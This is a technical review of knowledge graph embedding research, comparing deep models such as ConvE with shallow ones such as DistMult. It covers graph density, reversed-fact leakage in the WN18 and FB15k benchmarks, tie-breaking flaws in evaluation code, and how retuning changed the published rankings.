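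The eight pairs of values in their table give a correlation of 0.54, not 0.83. The 0.83 also appears in the first version of the paper, so it may predate some revised scores. Either way, the correlation is fragile. Three of the eight points are versions of Countries, a small benchmark in which the model has to name a country's region. Their PageRanks are similar, but the error reduction is 0 on one and 18.6 on another. Both models scored perfectly on the version with 0, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.76. PageRank values also normally sum to 1 over a graph, so entities in a tiny graph like Countries get high values whatever its structure.

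The five larger graphs are more informative. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) retrained both models on all five, using the best implementation available for each and published settings where they existed. The last two columns of the table are ConvE's Hits@10 minus DistMult's.

| Graph | Mean PageRank (× 10⁻³) | ConvE's lead, Dettmers and colleagues | ConvE's lead, 2020 retraining |
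|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.104 | −0.010 | +0.005 |
| WN18 | 0.125 | +0.019 | +0.011 |
| FB15k | 0.599 | +0.049 | −0.014 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.733 | +0.072 | −0.014 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.988 | +0.120 | −0.004 |

In the original scores, ConvE's lead grows with each increase in PageRank, as the hypothesis predicts. After retraining, the trend disappears, and DistMult is slightly ahead on the three graphs where ConvE should do best. Most of the change came from DistMult. Its Hits@10 rose by 0.12 on YAGO3-10 and 0.07 on FB15k-237 but by only about 0.01 on the two WordNet graphs, while ConvE's moved by less than 0.03 on every graph. The original trend therefore probably reflects how badly the early DistMult runs did on dense graphs rather than a limit of DistMult's formula.

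This also weakens the deletion experiment. If a well-trained DistMult already beats ConvE on the full FB15k, then the sparse version only widens DistMult's lead rather than reversing the ranking.

### What later studies found about density

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* also tested something close to relation-specific indegree within each graph. For the question (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), it counted the other people listed as US nationals in the training data. The more there were, the more often almost every model, deep or shallow, ranked the right answer first. The effect mostly reversed for the question (?, nationality, USA), where those same people are alternative correct answers. Filtered ranking keeps them from outranking the target, but they still seem to make it harder to predict. A popular entity can therefore make one question easier and another harder, which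 a single average for the whole graph doesn't show.

Other work also finds that well-connected entities are easier to predict. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) concludes that the number of links an entity has partly determines how well models predict it. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Complexity via Semantic, Spectral, and Structural Metrics* (2025) finds that higher PageRank correlates with better Hits@10, and a greater variety of relations with lower MRR. Neither finding is specific to deep models.

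Lv, Han and colleagues (2020) provided a more direct test in *Dynamic Anticipation and Completion for Multi-Hop Reasoning over Sparse Knowledge Graph*, where they made sparse graphs by keeping a random 10%, 20% or 50% of the facts in FB15k-237. ConvE beat DistMult at every level. Its lead was largest on the sparsest graph, where its MRR was 0.245 against DistMult's 0.074. With half of the facts kept, ConvE scored 0.313 and DistMult 0.180. This is the opposite of what Dettmers and colleagues predicted.

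There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, random deletion leaves the popular entities far more popular than the rest, since an entity with 10,000 links still has about 1,000. Second, the DistMult scores look too low. *Explainable Sparse Knowledge Graph Completion via High-order Graph Reasoning Network* (2022) reran both models on the 10% graph after a small search over settings, and ConvE's lead fell from 0.171 to 0.022 (0.165 against 0.144). ConvE's score also fell by a third, so the two studies may have evaluated the models differently.

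ConvE's lead on these graphs may not be due to its depth. Lv and colleagues also tested TuckER, a model with no non-linear layer in which all relations share one learned table of weights for combining embeddings. It scored 0.252 on the 10% graph and 0.314 on the 50% graph, practically the same as ConvE. Both models learn shared weights on top of the embeddings. Because these weights are trained on every fact in the graph, they could well be useful when each entity has only a handful of facts, with or without a non-linear layer.

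*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) also found DistMult ahead of ConvE on a larger graph, the biomedical openbiolink. With vectors of length 200, DistMult's MRR was 0.302 ± 0.002 across runs and ConvE's was 0.286, with a spread that rounds to zero. Longer vectors narrowed the gap, with DistMult at 0.316 and ConvE at 0.308. Replacing the single output distribution with a mixture of several then raised both models' MRR by about 0.03. This suggests that both models are limited by the final inner product, and that ConvE's extra layers cannot fix this because they come before it.

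Graph neural networks such as CompGCN give more support to the idea that complex models do poorly on sparse data. On the 10% graph, adding CompGCN's layers before DistMult lowered the MRR from 0.144 to 0.139, which *Explainable Sparse Knowledge Graph Completion via High-order Graph Reasoning Network* attributes to "training difficulty". A version with no learned weights in the step that combines neighbours beat CompGCN on that graph but not on the denser ones.

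*LightKG* (2025) found something similar in recommender systems that use knowledge graphs. With 10% or 20% of the data, simple graph networks such as KGCN often beat elaborate ones such as KGAT. The study retuned every model at each level of sparsity, which Dettmers and colleagues don't report doing. But its simple models are still neural networks, so it compares simpler networks with more complex ones, not a model like DistMult with one like ConvE. Neither study reports training errors to support its explanation.

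Nobody seems to have rerun the original deletion experiment with both models tuned on each altered graph. The experiment's other weakness, its small number of graphs, can also be fixed. *Flock* (2025) compares two deep models, Flock and ULTRA, on 53 graphs that they can handle without retraining, and finds that Flock tends to do better on the sparse ones, a statistically significant result. Flock explores a graph by random walks, which take longer to cover all the links when the graph is dense. This explanation is specific to Flock, but a similar comparison of ConvE and DistMult over that many graphs would be much stronger evidence than a correlation over eight datasets.

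## Reversed facts and tied scores in knowledge graph benchmarks

Faults in the benchmarks and evaluation code changed the published ranking of simple and complex models. Many test facts in WN18 and FB15k were reversed training facts, so a model could do well by learning which relations reverse each other. On the cleaned versions of these graphs, well-trained DistMult and ConvE models perform almost equally well. Some evaluation code also ranked the correct answer ahead of any other candidates with the same score, which made two neural models look far better than ConvE on FB15k-237 when they were much worse. Critics have also argued that the standard ranking test overrates simple models. They are right about DistMult, but they didn't test any deep models.

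### Facts turned round

In WordNet, the relation "hypernym" is the reverse of "hyponym". Suppose the test question is (feline, hyponym, ?) and the correct answer is "cat". If the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), a model can find the answer just by learning that the two relations are reverses of each other.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, traced the problem in FB15k to Freebase, which stored each new fact together with its reverse. The random split into training and test sets separated many of these pairs. In practice nobody would need to predict one fact in a pair, because its reverse would already be in the graph.

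Akrami and colleagues counted 93% of WN18's test facts and 70% of FB15k's as reversals of training facts, while Ravishankar and colleagues reported 72% and 54%. The WN18 figures differ because of symmetric relations such as "derivationally related form", which are their own reverse. Akrami and colleagues found 4,658 reversed facts among the 5,000 in the test set, and 1,052 of them belong to symmetric relations. Leaving those out gives 3,606, or 72.12%, which matches the lower figure. On FB15k, Ravishankar and colleagues treated two relations as reverses if at least 80% of their training facts matched, while Akrami and colleagues used Freebase's own list of reverse relations. Ravishankar and colleagues probably missed pairs that fell just short of the cut-off.

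### A rule that only looks up reversals

Dettmers and colleagues measured how much these facts help by writing a rule that only looks up reversals. It searches the training set for pairs of relations where a fact in one nearly always comes with the reversed fact in the other. The cut-off for "nearly always" is lowered to allow for facts held out for the validation and test sets. About 18% of FB15k is held out, so its cut-off is 99% − 18% = 81%. The cut-off for WN18 is about 92%.

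The rule answers a test question by looking for matching reversed facts. If it finds one, it ranks the entity from that fact first. If it finds several, it puts their entities at the top in random order, and if it finds none, it gives the correct answer a random rank. The table compares the rule's MRR with the scores Dettmers and colleagues list for learned models.

| Model | WN18 | FB15k | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
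|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 0.963 | 0.660 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.654 | 0.43 | 0.241 |
| ComplEx | 0.941 | 0.692 | 0.44 | 0.247 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.657 | 0.43 | 0.325 |

The rule beats all three learned models on WN18, and it narrowly beats DistMult and ConvE on FB15k. ConvE's FB15k score here is the revised one, as Dettmers later could not replicate the original 0.745. By Hits@10 on FB15k, the rule scores 66.0% and ConvE 83.1%, because the rule has no basis for ranking answers when it finds no reversed fact.

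Akrami and colleagues got similar results with a rule of their own. It ranked the correct answer first for 96.4% of questions on WN18 and 71.6% on FB15k. The best embedding models in their tests scored 94.6% and 73.8%.

### The cleaned benchmarks

Toutanova and Chen had pointed out the problem in 2015 and built FB15k-237 to fix it. They took the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and kept only one from each group of duplicate or reversed relations. They also dropped every test fact whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. Dettmers and colleagues later made WN18RR by keeping one relation from each reversed pair in WN18.

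The reversal rule is almost useless on FB15k-237, but it still scores 0.35 on WN18RR because WN18RR kept its symmetric relations. For example, if the training set contains (question, derivationally related form, inquire), the test set can contain the reversed fact. About a third of WN18RR's test facts have a reversed copy in the training set.

These facts account for a large part of every model's score. Akrami and colleagues split the WN18RR results by relation type. On many-to-many relations, which include most of the symmetric facts, DistMult and ConvE both had a Hits@10 of about 95%. On many-to-one relations, which make up nearly half the test set, DistMult's Hits@10 was 34% when predicting the tail and 6% when predicting the head. ConvE's figures were 31% and 12%.

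This may explain why ComplEx beat ER-MLP on WN18RR, which Ravishankar and colleagues thought was free of reversals. ComplEx can make a relation exactly symmetric by setting the imaginary part of its vector to zero, while ER-MLP can only approximate symmetry. ER-MLP's MRR of 0.366 was barely higher than the reversal rule's. Scores for each relation would show whether symmetric facts caused the gap, but Ravishankar and colleagues didn't publish them.

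FB15k-237 has the opposite problem, because its filter removed some legitimate test facts. If someone was born and died in the same city, neither fact makes the other redundant, but the filter excludes one from the test set if the other is in the training set. The filter also prevents models from seeing the reverse of a symmetric test fact during training. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* found that all the models it tested did very badly on FB15k-237's symmetric relations, and gives this as a possible reason.

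Dettmers and colleagues also recommended YAGO3-10, where their rule scored only 0.01. But that rule detects reversed facts, and YAGO3-10's main flaw is duplicated facts. Two relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", make up 65% of its training facts and mostly link the same athletes to the same teams. After Akrami and colleagues removed one of these relations and the redundant symmetric facts, ConvE's MRR fell from 0.542 to 0.204 and DistMult's from 0.51 to 0.192, which cut ConvE's lead from about 0.03 to 0.012.

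Researchers still regularly use the cleaned benchmarks despite these faults. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of scholarly publications, describes WN18RR and FB15k-237 as standard testbeds. *OMNIA* (2026) uses FB15k-237 to evaluate a method that completes graphs with large language models.

### Which models gained from the reversals

Reversed facts didn't consistently favour either simple or complex models. The clearest evidence is in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, which retrained 16 embedding models on both the original and cleaned graphs. It also tested AnyBURL, a system that learns logical rules. The table gives the MRR for AnyBURL and four of the embedding models, including ConvR, a variant of ConvE that builds its filters from the relation's embedding.

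| Graph | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | ConvR | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| WN18RR | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.485 |
| FB15k | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.835 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.313 | 0.349 | 0.305 | 0.346 | 0.324 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.527 | 0.528 |

ConvE scores 0.121 higher than DistMult on WN18 but 0.096 lower on FB15k. On the cleaned versions of both graphs, the two models are within 0.01 of each other. Someone who tested on only one of the original graphs would have concluded that depth either helps a lot or hurts, depending on the graph.

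DistMult's formula probably explains why the results differ between the two original graphs. DistMult can represent a pair of reversed relations by giving both the same vector. This works well on FB15k, where most relations link different types of thing, such as films and directors. On WN18, relations link words to other words, so the shared vector can produce wrong answers. If "hyponym" and "hypernym" have the same vector, DistMult gives "carnivore" a high score as a hyponym of "feline" because it is a hypernym of "feline". The correct answer is still near the top but is less often first. DistMult's scores on WN18 fit this explanation, with 94.6% of correct answers in the top ten (Hits@10) but only 72.6% in first place.

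Akrami and colleagues make a broader claim, that most of the progress since TransE was on reversed and duplicate facts. In their tests, ConvE led TransE by 0.307 in MRR on FB15k but by only 0.017 on FB15k-237. Of the FB15k test facts that ConvE ranked higher than TransE did, 78% had a reversed or duplicate copy in the training set. That share is little or no higher than the share among all the test facts, which is between 70% and 78%. Their stricter check is more convincing, because the share was 91% among the facts that ConvE ranked first and TransE didn't. Some of the differences between models may be due to tuning, since they used the settings that came with each model's code.

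AnyBURL is a harder baseline to beat than the reversal rule. It samples paths from the training graph and turns them into general rules, such as "someone born in a city in Canada is probably a Canadian national", then keeps the rules that pass a quality check. It took 100 seconds to train on WN18 and FB15k and 1,000 seconds on the other graphs, while many embedding models took hours. It had the best MRR of any model on WN18RR. ConvR was the only deep model to beat it on any of the five graphs, and did so only on FB15k-237. ComplEx, a shallow model, beat it on three of the five.

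Rules still depend on which patterns the data contains. Akrami and colleagues tested an older rule system, AMIE, and its MRR fell from 0.797 on FB15k to 0.308 on FB15k-237. The latter score is slightly above ConvE's 0.305 in the same tests, but below the 0.355 of the shallow model TuckER.

### When many candidates get the same score

In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) became suspicious of some new neural models because their gains were uneven across benchmarks. ConvKB, for example, had a published MRR 22% higher than ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 42% lower on WN18RR. They found that ConvKB often gave many candidates exactly the same score. For one question on FB15k-237, 8,520 of the 14,541 candidates tied with the correct answer.

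The ties come from the network's activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a hidden unit gives −3 for one candidate and −0.2 for another, both become 0. If this happens in nearly every unit, the two candidates can get identical final scores. On average, 87% of the units in ConvKB and 92% of those in CapsE, a related model, were zero after this step, compared with 41% in ConvE.

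ConvE is also less prone to ties because it uses the tail's embedding only in the final inner product, so two different tails almost never get exactly the same score. ConvKB and CapsE feed the tail's embedding through the network along with the head's and the relation's, so the zeros can erase the differences between tails. On FB15k-237, an average of 125 wrong candidates tied with the correct answer in ConvKB and 197 in CapsE, compared with 0.002 in ConvE.

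Ties do no harm if the evaluation code handles them fairly. But a common way to compute a rank is to count the candidates with a strictly higher score and add one, which puts the correct answer ahead of everything it ties with. Suppose the correct answer and 99 wrong ones share the top score. This method gives the correct answer rank 1 and a reciprocal rank of 1. If the code breaks the tie at random, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and the expected reciprocal rank is

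(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100 = 0.052

The correct answer has a 10% chance of ranking in the top ten. Using the average rank, 50.5, instead gives a reciprocal rank of only 0.020 and never counts towards Hits@10, so even two reasonable methods can give different results. With the flawed method, a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect MRR.

Sun and colleagues re-evaluated the models on FB15k-237, placing the correct answer first, at random or last among the answers with the same score. They also tested KBAT, which builds each entity's vector from its neighbours and uses ConvKB as its last layer. The table shows the MRR.

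| Model | Published | Correct answer first | Random | Correct answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

With random tie-breaking, ConvKB and CapsE fall from well above ConvE to well below it. KBAT falls just as far, from 0.518 to 0.157, but not because of ties, since its score is the same under all three tie-breaking methods. Its original code let test facts leak into the step that chooses false examples for training, and Sun and colleagues fixed this before running their tests. The whole drop therefore seems to come from fixing the leak.

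On WN18RR, random tie-breaking made almost no difference to ConvKB (0.248 published, 0.249 re-evaluated) or CapsE (0.415 both times). KBAT's score fell from 0.440 to 0.412, again with the leak fixed. CapsE had an unfair advantage on this graph because it started from word vectors trained on outside text.

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* reports an even more extreme case on YAGO3-10. CapsE had an MRR of 1.000 when the code ranked the correct answer first among tied candidates, and 0.000 when it gave the correct answer the average rank of the tied candidates. Under the second rule, its mean rank was 60,676 out of about 123,000 entities, as one would expect if nearly every candidate had the same score.

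Part of CapsE's weakness may be a training problem. The same study replaced CapsE's ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. This removed nearly all the effect of ties on FB15k and raised the MRR there from 0.087 to 0.289. Such an improvement from a small change would be expected if training were the problem, because a unit stuck at zero passes no learning signal back to its weights. But leaky units also preserve differences between candidates at test time, so the gain doesn't prove that training was the cause. CapsE still scored far below TransE, which reached 0.628, even though CapsE starts from trained TransE embeddings.

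Ties can also come from rounding. CrossE, another model in the study, ends with a sigmoid function, which maps scores into the range from 0 to 1. Very high scores end up so close to 1 that the computer stores them as the same number. The sigmoid never changes the order of the exact scores, so the researchers could leave it out at test time. When they did, the two ways of handling ties gave almost the same results.

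### Does the ranking test flatter simple models?

Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, argue that the questions in the standard test are too easy. Every question comes from a true fact, so it always makes sense and has an answer. Someone filling gaps in a graph can't rely on that, so they need a model that also gives low scores to nonsense such as (Ulm, born in, Einstein), which the standard test never checks.

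Their alternative is to take one relation at a time and rank every possible pair of entities, about 224 million pairs per relation for FB15k. They remove the pairs that appear in the training and validation data, then count how many test facts are among the top 100 that remain. They average this measure, Hits@100, over relations, giving more weight to those with more test facts. They searched for the best settings separately for each test, and the options included training with false examples in which both entities were random.

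The table compares the two tests, with all figures in percent. RuleN is a rule-based system. The last column comes from the preprint by Wang and colleagues, who also tried removing pairs whose entities were of the wrong type, such as a city listed as born in a person.

| Model | WN18, standard Hits@10 | WN18, pair Hits@100 | FB15k-237, standard Hits@10 | FB15k-237, pair Hits@100 | FB15k-237, pairs with type filter |
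|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 93.7 | 9.7 | 43.2 | 4.2 | 18.1 |
| TransE | 90.8 | 31.5 | 46.6 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| RESCAL | 93.9 | 60.9 | 42.7 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| ComplEx | 94.8 | 90.4 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| RuleN | 95.8 | 96.8 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

On WN18, all five models score within five points of each other on the standard test, but DistMult scores 81 points below ComplEx on the pair test. This gap is clearly due to DistMult's symmetry. In the preprint's results for single relations, all of DistMult's top 100 pairs for the symmetric relation "derivationally related form" were test facts, compared with none for "hypernymy". The pair test removes the training facts but leaves in their reversals, which DistMult scores just as highly. These reversals far outnumber the test facts, so they can easily fill the top 100.

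Some of the high-ranking pairs that count as errors may be true facts missing from the data. Wang and colleagues checked this on WN18's five most common relations by working out which extra facts followed from symmetry and transitivity. With those facts included, TransE's count of correct pairs for hyponymy rose from 18 to 32 out of 100, but DistMult's counts didn't change.

The type filter matters more for practical use. On FB15k-237, it cuts ComplEx's lead over DistMult from 12.4 points to 3.7, because most reversed pairs have the wrong types. DistMult's flaw therefore does much less harm where a graph records each entity's type, as Freebase does. The filter can't help much on WordNet, where a reversed pair often has the right types.

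More expressive models didn't always do better in these results. RESCAL can represent anything DistMult can, yet on WN18RR its Hits@100 was 13.8%, against DistMult's 17.8%. On FB15k-237, without the type filter, TransE did best. Every embedding model in the study was shallow. Wang and colleagues left out ConvE because its architecture doesn't directly support this kind of ranking, so the pair test doesn't show whether a deep model would have done better.

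## What happened when old knowledge graph models were retuned

Better training closed most of the gap between old shallow models and newer deep ones. DistMult's formula has stayed the same since 2014, yet its MRR on FB15k more than doubled in three years as researchers changed how they trained it. Ruffinelli and colleagues later ran the same search over training settings for five models, and ConvE dropped from first place to fourth on FB15k-237. ConvE was ahead of DistMult again in a larger benchmark, so their ranking seems to depend on how the search is designed. Neither study fairly tests the neural scorers that need the most computation, such as the NTN.

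### One formula, four scores

Kadlec and colleagues compared their DistMult results on FB15k with those from three earlier studies: the original by Yang and colleagues, one by Toutanova and Chen, and one by Trouillon and colleagues, who also proposed ComplEx.

| Who trained DistMult | Loss | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Margin | 0.35 | 57.7% |
| Toutanova and Chen | Softmax | 0.555 | 79.7% |
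| Trouillon and colleagues | Logistic | 0.654 | 82.4% |
| Kadlec and colleagues | Softmax | 0.798 | 89.3% |

By Hits@10, the last version beat 27 of the 29 published models that Kadlec and colleagues compared it with. They trained it with a softmax loss (a form of cross-entropy), the Adam optimiser and up to 2,000 wrong answers for each correct one. Yang and colleagues had used a margin loss, AdaGrad and two wrong answers per correct one. Kadlec and colleagues also lengthened the vectors from 100 numbers to 512, which made the model about five times larger without changing its formula. Batch size was the only choice they measured separately in any detail. Raising it from 16 to 2,048, with the vector length and the number of wrong answers fixed, added 14.2 points to Hits@10.

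Part of the improvement probably came from FB15k's reversed facts, which a better-trained DistMult could use more effectively. The early DistMult can't have used them well, because its 2014 score of 0.35 is far below the 0.660 that Dettmers and colleagues got from a rule that only looks up reversals.

The same retuning didn't help on WN18, where the best single DistMult had an MRR of 0.797, slightly below the 0.83 reported in 2014. Kadlec and colleagues had tried fewer settings on that graph, but DistMult's symmetry is a more likely reason, because training can't correct the errors it causes. In *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018) found that symmetry could affect 4% of the test questions in FB15k and 60% of those in WN18.

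The comparison with the other 29 models was also uneven, because Kadlec and colleagues tuned DistMult but took the other scores from the literature. They acknowledged this and asked whether other models would gain as much from similar tuning. One neural model, Implicit ReasoNet, still had a higher Hits@10 on FB15k than the tuned DistMult, reaching 92.7% without any retuning.

### Why the loss and the wrong answers matter

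A softmax loss turns the scores for a question into probabilities:

P(t | h, r) = exp(f(h, r, t)) / Σ exp(f(h, r, t′))

The sum runs over the correct answer and all the wrong ones in the comparison, and the loss is −log P for the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 and three wrong ones score 4, 2.5 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.23 for the correct answer and 0.62, 0.14 and 0.01 for the wrong ones. Training pushes each wrong answer's score down in proportion to its probability, so the one scoring 4 is pushed down more than four times as hard as the one scoring 2.5. A margin loss with a margin of 1 pushes equally hard on both, although only the first outranks the correct answer.

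The number of wrong answers in each comparison matters because the loss can only act on the ones included. Suppose ten of FB15k's 14,951 entities wrongly outrank the correct one. A random draw of two entities will include one of those ten about once in 750 tries, so nearly every training step compares the correct entity only with entities it already outranks. A draw of 2,000 will include at least one of the ten about three times in four.

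Jain, Rathi and colleagues (2020) tested this with ComplEx on FB15k in *Knowledge Base Completion: Baseline Strikes Back (Again)*. The MRR rose steeply with the number of wrong answers and levelled off at around 2,000. They then trained ComplEx against every entity in the graph, and its MRR rose from 0.31 to 0.35 on FB15k-237, from 0.42 to 0.47 on WN18RR and from 0.51 to 0.58 on YAGO3-10. SimplE, another shallow model, gained more on FB15k-237, rising from 0.23 to 0.34. The change narrowed the gap between the two models on that graph from 0.08 to 0.01.

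Training against every entity takes modest computing resources for any model whose last step is an inner product. In a longer version of their paper, Jain and colleagues explain that one matrix multiplication gives all the scores. For 1,000 questions on FB15k-237 with vectors of length 200, the computer has to hold about 18 million numbers. For a distance model such as TransE, standard software stores every difference between vectors before adding them up, which takes 2.9 billion numbers, or about 12 GB. Another distance formula avoids this memory problem, but it lowered TransE's MRR on FB15k by 0.078.

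ConvE also ends in an inner product, and Dettmers and colleagues trained it against all entities from the start. That training alone could give it an advantage of several points of MRR over their margin-trained DistMult. ER-MLP and the NTN can't score all entities at once this way, because every candidate answer has to go through the network separately.

The batch-size result is harder to interpret because Kadlec and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001. Smaller batches average over fewer facts, so their updates are noisier, and a rate that suits batches of 2,048 may be too high for batches of 16. When Ruffinelli and colleagues let the other settings vary too, the best DistMult with a batch size below 1,024 was only 0.002 worse in MRR on FB15k-237. Their smallest batch was 128 and the graph was different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that much of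 the 14.2 points came from combining small batches with a fixed learning rate. Increasing the batch size also stops helping eventually, because each pass through the data gives fewer updates, which probably limited the NTN's performance in 2014.

### Penalties and reversed copies

Shallow models can overfit too. With vectors of length 512, DistMult has about 7.4 million entity parameters on FB15k-237 and only 272,115 training triples. Regularisation limits memorisation, usually by penalising large numbers in the embeddings. The standard penalty is the sum of their squares, but Lacroix and colleagues argued that for products of three vectors, the penalty should be the sum of the cubed absolute values.

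Suppose one position of the vectors has to contribute 8 to a triple's score. Both penalties are smallest when all three numbers are 2, which gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for the squares and 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 for the cubes. If eight positions contribute 1 each instead, all the numbers are 1 and both sums are 24. The squared penalty therefore favours putting the whole score in one position, while the cubed penalty is the same either way. Lacroix and colleagues proved that the cubed penalty corresponds to a proper norm on the whole three-way table of facts and that the squared penalty doesn't, although it does for two-way tables such as film ratings.

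The new penalty helped only a little. Another change by Lacroix and colleagues had a far larger effect on CP, a 1927 model that resembles DistMult but gives each entity one vector for when it is the head of a fact and another for when it is the tail. CP normally does badly because training on a fact with Boston as the tail doesn't update Boston's head vector. They added a reversed copy of every training fact, with a new relation for the reversed direction, so that each fact trained both vectors of both entities. CP's MRR on FB15k rose from 0.40 to 0.86. The MRR of ComplEx, which already shares numbers between the two roles, rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

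This change helps more than usual on FB15k because so many of the test facts are reversals. It still matters for the comparison with deep models because ConvE was trained with it too. Ali and colleagues found that ConvE's published code adds reversed copies to the training data, although the ConvE paper doesn't mention it, and that this step seems essential for reproducing the results.

### Five models under one search

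Ruffinelli and colleagues ran the first broad search that treated a deep model and its shallow rivals equally. They chose RESCAL, TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and tested them on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. The search covered

- three losses (margin, binary cross-entropy and softmax cross-entropy) and three ways of choosing wrong answers, including two that use every entity;
- vector lengths of 128, 256 and 512, batch sizes from 128 to 1,024, and learning rates from 0.0001 to 1;
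- Adam or AdaGrad, four ways of setting the initial values, and reversed copies or none;
- penalties on absolute values, squares or cubes, or no penalty, plus dropout rates of up to 50%.

For each workable combination of loss function and way of choosing wrong answers for training, the researchers tried 30 configurations spread evenly over the remaining search space. That gave 210 trials per graph for each of the four models with seven combinations, and 60 for TransE, which had two. Each trial ran for at most 400 passes through the data, and they dropped any model still below an MRR of 0.05 after 50 passes. They then spent 20 more trials tuning the numerical settings of the best configuration, choosing each trial based on earlier results. They trained the best configuration from this search five times and kept the run with the highest validation MRR.

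The table compares their test results with the first MRR that anyone published for each model on each graph.

| Model | FB15k-237, first | FB15k-237, retuned | WN18RR, first | WN18RR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.467 |
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| DistMult | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.430 | 0.452 |
| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.430 | 0.442 |

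ConvE also improved, but on FB15k-237 it went from leading DistMult by 0.084 to trailing it by 0.004. RESCAL, which dates from 2011, had the highest score on that dataset, 0.357, which also beat the published 0.350 of SACN, a newer convolutional model.

RESCAL's result counts against the usual explanation for the NTN's defeat, which is that many weights per relation cause overfitting. The winning version had vectors of length 128 and therefore 16,384 weights for each relation, compared with a few hundred in DistMult. FB15k-237 has about 1,150 training triples per relation, roughly three times as many as FB15k, which would have helped limit overfitting. The winning version also used dropout on both its entity and relation parameters.

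Much of DistMult's larger improvement is due to the loss function. All five models did best with softmax cross-entropy on both graphs. On FB15k-237, the best DistMult with any other loss was 0.031 worse on the validation data, and the best ComplEx was 0.038 worse, but the best ConvE was only 0.004 worse. An early comparison with the wrong loss would therefore have hurt the shallow models far more than ConvE.

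Most other settings made little difference, as long as the remaining ones could be retuned. Changing the type of penalty usually lowered the score on FB15k-237 by less than 0.01, except for TransE. But the best models all used some regularisation. The best DistMult on FB15k-237 had 46% dropout on its entity vectors, while the best ConvE had no dropout on its entity vectors but 49% on its filters' output. Both the shallow and the deep models seem to have needed protection from overfitting.

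### What happened to the dense-graph claim

The retuned scores add to the evidence against the claim by Dettmers and colleagues that deep models win on dense graphs. After an equal search, DistMult beats ConvE by 0.004 on the dense FB15k-237 and by 0.010 on the sparser WN18RR. ConvE may still fall less far behind on dense graphs, but a difference of 0.006 between two graphs is very weak evidence for that.

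The spread of results across settings may explain the original pattern. ConvE had the best median trial of any model on FB15k-237, the denser graph, but DistMult and ComplEx had much higher medians on WN18RR, the sparser one. Someone who tried only a few settings would probably find ConvE ahead of DistMult on FB15k-237 and behind it on WN18RR, even though DistMult at its best outperforms ConvE on both.

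ConvE's results also complicate the idea that deep models lose because they are hard to train. On FB15k-237, ConvE was the easiest of the five models to get a decent result from, but it still finished fourth. Training difficulty remains a reasonable explanation on WN18RR, where ConvE's median was lower.

### A larger benchmark, with a different winner

Ali and colleagues tested 21 models in 73,683 experiments, which took 24,804 hours of GPU time. They ran a separate search for every combination of model, loss, method of choosing wrong answers, and use of reversed copies. Each search stopped after 100 trials or 24 hours. The table gives the best Hits@10 for seven of the models. Kinships is a small graph of family relations among 104 people. A dash means they didn't test the model on that graph.

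| Model | Kinships | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 98.6% | 60.1% | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| TuckER | 98.6% | 56.1% | 52.9% | – |
| ConvE | 98.6% | 56.3% | 49.2% | – |
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 53.9% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| DistMult | 93.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 55.6% |
| ER-MLP | 97.5% | 47.7% | 45.1% | 58.5% |
| NTN | 93.6% | 31.9% | 20.3% | – |

In the larger benchmark, ConvE beats DistMult and RESCAL on WN18RR and FB15k-237, the reverse of what Ruffinelli and colleagues found. They reported Hits@10 on FB15k-237 of 52.1% for ConvE, 53.1% for DistMult and 54.1% for RESCAL. All three models did worse in the larger benchmark, but the shallow ones dropped by about six to eight points and ConvE by only three.

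Regularisation may explain the difference. Ali and colleagues list no dropout rates or penalty weights in their search ranges, and their longest vectors had 256 numbers. Those limits would hurt a DistMult model that works best with nearly half of its entity numbers switched off, while ConvE's usual design includes dropout. The WN18RR results need a different explanation, because DistMult scored about the same in both studies (52.6% and 53.1%) and ConvE did much better in the larger one (56.3% against 50.4%). Ruffinelli and colleagues seem to have missed a good ConvE configuration on WN18RR, or passed over it because they selected models by MRR rather than Hits@10.

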